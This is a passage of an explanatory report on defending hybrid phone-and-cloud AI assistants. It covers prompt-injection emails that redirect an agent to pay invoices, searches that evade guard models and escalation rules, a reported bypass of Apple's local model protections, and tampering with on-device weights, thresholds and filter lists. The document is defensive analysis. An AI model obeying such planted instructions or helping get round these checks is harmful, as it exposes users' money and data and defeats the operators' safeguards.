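The router often chooses a model before the assistant reads text written by outsiders. If a user says, "Open the plumber's email and pay the invoice," the router judges only that sentence, before the assistant opens the email and reads any instructions planted in it.

Bhatti and Vaddina found that a router could do little about this on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which software agents meet planted instructions. Even a perfect router that had to choose a model in advance could reduce harm by at most two percentage points, partly because the safest model hardly ever failed. After the router has chosen, much depends on whether the model recognizes the trap, and an attacker can influence that too. In another set of tests, an attacker who knew which model it faced cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 showed signs of recognition by 19.6 points. No other model's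 rate changed, but only GPT-5.4's was high enough to fall.

Millions of phones run the same model, so an outsider who targets phones can often guess which one it is. This makes an escalation rule fragile if it waits for the local model to flag something suspicious. Bhatti and Vaddina combined logged runs to estimate that the attack on recognition could raise or lower total harm, depending on which model took over when the first one raised no alarm. Testing the alarm alone would not have shown this dependence on the second model.

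The phone should run its escalation rule again whenever new outside text arrives. It should score that text separately from the user's own words, and the text should be able to raise the risk score but never lower it. Rules about actions are even more robust, because a payment is risky whatever an email says about it. Bhatti and Vaddina tried four sets of such rules, and no attack succeeded in the runs they compared. The models also seem to have recognized the attacks in those runs, so the rules may not be the only reason the attacks failed. Rules about actions also can't prevent harm caused by the answer itself. If a web page gives a false dose of paracetamol and the local model repeats it, there is no action to block.

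### What the files give away

An attacker may be able to learn much more by copying files from a device.

| File on the device | What a copy reveals | What an altered version does |
|---|---|---|
| The local model's weights | Everything the model can do, for study without limits or records | Answers without refusing |
| The guard model | Which requests it fails to flag | Labels everything safe |
| The threshold | How much risk the rule tolerates | Keeps every request on the phone |
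| Filter lists | Which words and subjects the company blocks, and which it forgot | Blocks nothing |

Phones of the same type hold the same files, so one person who extracts them can share them with everyone. A copy on another computer also has no daily quota, and the company can't tell that anyone is studying it.

An attack on a local model doesn't always require access to the files stored on the device. In 2026, RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reported that researchers at the security organization had bypassed the protections of Apple's local model in 76% of tests with 100 prompts. It also reported that Apple had since hardened iOS and macOS 26.4 against the attack.

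An owner who can alter the software doesn't need to find a gap in the rule. The rule runs on the phone and determines whether to call the local model or the server. An altered client (the program on the user's device) can send every request to the local model, and the server can't intervene because it never receives those requests.

An owner who alters the software can extract whatever the local weights contain. Getting anything that only the cloud model contains still requires a request to the server, where the company controls the checks. Most defences therefore protect either the files on the phone or the cloud service, but not both.

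### Signed and encrypted models

A digital signature lets the phone confirm that a file came from the company and hasn't changed since. The phone refuses to load any model, threshold or filter list with an invalid signature. This stops malware from replacing the guard with one that passes everything, unless the malware has also taken over the operating system. The phone must also refuse outdated files, because an old filter list with a known gap still has a valid signature.

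The operating system carries out the check, so an owner who can change the operating system can remove it. Apple lets Mac owners switch off some of the system's protections, as Dittmar and colleagues did. Phone owners can switch off much less, so a signature is a stronger barrier on phones.

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but the phone has to decrypt them before it can run the model. The decrypted weights are then in working memory, where someone with full control of the device may be able to copy them. A phone's security chip could hold a small secret such as a key, but a model with billions of weights is far too big. As far as RSAC could determine, users and apps can't read the unencrypted weights of Apple's local model. That finding applies to people who leave the operating system intact, and after a single successful extraction, the weights would no longer be secret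 for any phone with that model.

### Device attestation

Private Cloud Compute servers prove to the phone which software they run. In device attestation, the phone instead proves to the server that its software is genuine. Apple and Google both offer developers attestation services. A server could use the proof to decide whether to trust a phone's risk label, or whether to answer its requests at all.

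Without such proof, a server can't safely assume that a request came from the company's own features. To run benchmarks, Dittmar and colleagues used their own program to send more than 40,000 requests to Apple's servers in about 20 hours of continuous testing. The servers answered the program, even though Apple offered no general chat feature on that system and no access for outside developers at the time.

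Attestation has no effect on a phone that never contacts the server. A company could lock the local model with a key that expires after a week, and renew the key only for phones that prove their software is genuine. Like a time limit on offline use, this would also lock out legitimate users who are offline for long periods, such as people at sea. An expired key also wouldn't stop someone from using a copy of the unlocked weights.

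The proof describes only the software that the phone loaded, so an attacker may still exploit a fault in that software afterwards. It also can't establish that the person typing means well. A server that strictly requires the proof would shut out people who alter their phones for good reasons, including security researchers and owners of old phones that no longer get updates. And if the proof identified the device, it would remove much of the privacy that anonymous tokens provide.

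### Secret and random checks

A company can keep its best guard on the server, where nobody can copy it, but attackers can still learn about it from its decisions. *GateDrain* (2026) studied small image classifiers that pass difficult pictures to a larger one. An attacker who could observe only the routing needed at most 31 observations per picture to work out how to change the decision. Hiding the route would not have helped much, because a local answer took 1.3 milliseconds and a cloud answer took 27.4. An assistant that doesn't say which tier answered may also reveal this through its delay. Keeping the guard secret also conflicts with Apple's promise to publish its server software for inspection.

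Random variation in a check's answers makes the check harder to learn. Kisielewicz and colleagues used an automated search to look for versions of unfamiliar attacks that the fast model would not escalate. Against a commercial model called Jev, the search succeeded with 43% of the attacks within 300 queries. But Jev's answers to the same request vary, and it escalated the successful versions 60% of the time when the researchers sent them again. Another model, Clef, always gives the same answer to the same request, so the 26% of attacks that the search got past it within 150 queries kept working.

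Retries can undo this advantage. If a rule escalates a certain request 60% of the time, one attempt has a 40% chance of staying on the phone. With three attempts, the chance that at least one stays there is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

A phone that escalates requests at random therefore needs to keep a record of those it catches. If it escalated all similar requests for the rest of the day after catching one, three attempts would give the user little more than the original 40%. An outsider who plants text in an email usually gets one attempt per victim and never learns the result, so randomness should work best against outsiders. It gives no protection against an owner who can delete the record or set the random numbers.

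### Server checks that distrust the phone's label

The phone's risk score is useful to the server, especially if the phone has rewritten the request and removed signs of distress. But an altered phone can report any score it likes. The server can benefit from honest phones without trusting dishonest ones if it computes its own score and uses the higher of the two:

s = max(s_phone, s_server)

Suppose an altered phone sends a risk score of 0, the server's own estimate is 0.6, and the server applies strict handling from 0.4 upward. Averaging the two scores would give 0.3, and the server would treat the request as ordinary. Taking the maximum gives 0.6, so the request still gets strict handling. A falsely high score would only bring the user a slower or more cautious answer.

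Taking the maximum also increases false alarms. If the phone and the server each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests, together they may flag nearly 4%. The server can also judge only the text it receives. If an altered phone sends "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol?" and leaves out the user's plan to poison someone, the server receives nothing suspicious.

### Rate limits

A limit on requests slows down anyone probing a rule by trial and error, but the searches in these studies needed at most a few hundred attempts. Someone who makes 20 requests a day passes 31 within two days. A limit low enough to stop a patient attacker would also stop ordinary users. Apple's limits apply to each long-lived token, and Dittmar and colleagues used more than 60 tokens in their tests. A server's limit also doesn't apply to a copy of the local model on someone's own computer.

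Rate limits are more useful for protecting the cloud service, provided the server limits escalations rather than total requests. *GateDrain* describes an attacker who sent no extra requests but caused more of the existing ones to escalate. Each escalated request took about 21 times as long to process in the cloud as on the device. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that altering harmless requests could make Clef escalate 97% of them. In the worked example, the rule escalated 2.44% of requests. If someone caused all of a user's requests to escalate, the cloud would receive 41 times as many from that user, while the total number of requests stayed the same. An outsider could use up a victim's daily allowance this way, so that a later medical question got no answer from the cloud model. The phone should therefore reserve part of the allowance for high-stakes questions.

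Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose requests go to the strong model unusually often. This might catch someone running up costs, but it would miss a user who evades a safety rule. That user has few or no escalations, just like someone who asks only about recipes and the weather.

### Fast rule updates

When researchers find a gap, the company has to close it on millions of phones. RSAC told Apple about its attack on 15 October 2025. On 9 April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* described the update that fixed it as recent. RSAC had no evidence that anyone misused the gap in the meantime. It estimated, very roughly, that 100,000 to more than a million people had apps that the attack could affect.

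Servers can get a fix sooner than phones. According to heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence*, Apple reportedly changed both its PCC servers and its operating systems. A new threshold or filter list is a small file that might reach phones within hours, while a new local model is a download of a gigabyte or more.

A rule written in a hurry can block harmless requests, and the company has less time to notice. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently*, a developer reported an increase in guardrail errors after hearing complaints from the app's users. The company could first run a new rule silently on some phones and count the requests it would have flagged before switching it on.

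Attackers can also compare an updated list with the old one to find what was wrong before, then try to exploit those flaws on phones that haven't updated. An owner who prefers the old rules can refuse the update. The server can then reject requests from that phone, but the owner may not want to use the server anyway.

### Keeping dangerous abilities out of the local model

Every defence described so far fails if the owner has complete control of the phone and wants only what the local model can write. Developers can still make the local model less useful for serious harm. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse and leaves the knowledge in the weights, so someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. If developers exclude detailed material about making poisons or weapons from the training text, there is much less for anyone to recover. They can also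 try to remove knowledge after training, but further training may bring some of it back.

This approach suits hybrid assistants especially well because the cloud model can keep the knowledge removed from the phone's model. A toxicologist with a legitimate question about a rare poison would still get an answer from the server, subject to its checks. People who have no connection, or who want to keep such questions on the phone, would lose access to those answers.

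The developer has to choose carefully what to leave out of the training text. A local model trained on nothing about paracetamol poisoning couldn't warn the user about the cold remedy. The text needs to cover the fact that too much paracetamol damages the liver and that early treatment works, but not how to give somebody the drug unnoticed. Many harms need no special knowledge. Writing a threatening letter takes the same skill as writing a polite one, so no choice of training text will remove that ability. An owner can also paste a document into the prompt and have the model explain it, which restores some of what the developer left out.

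### Do open models make tampering pointless?

Opponents of compulsory checks point out that anyone determined to do harm can download an unfiltered model. They could fairly add that anyone skilled enough to alter a phone's software doesn't need the phone's model, so protecting it is wasted effort, but whether they are right depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Could a downloaded model do the same? | Does the objection hold? |
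|---|---|---|
| The owner wants a scam letter or well-known facts about a poison | Yes, and often better | Yes |
| The owner wants something that only the cloud model can do | Perhaps not | No |
| A planted email makes the assistant send money or private messages | No, because it has no access to the user's accounts | No |
| Malware or a violent partner alters the advice that the owner receives | No, because the owner wouldn't be using it | No |
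| Someone asks for a way to hurt themselves or another person in a bad moment | Yes, but they may not go and find one | No, though this person wouldn't alter the software either |

The objection seems right for the scam letter and the poison. Many open models that run on a laptop are larger than Apple's standard local model, so hiding that model's weights from the device's owner does little to protect the people the owner might harm. Hiding the weights would matter more if a company trained a local model on the output of a much stronger one, and the local model picked up dangerous knowledge that open models lack.

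The other cases depend on something a download doesn't provide, such as access to the user's accounts, the user's trust or the abilities of the cloud model. Signed files, rules about actions and independent checks on the server protect these things even if everyone has a copy of the weights. A company with a limited budget should pay for these protections before trying to keep the local model secret.
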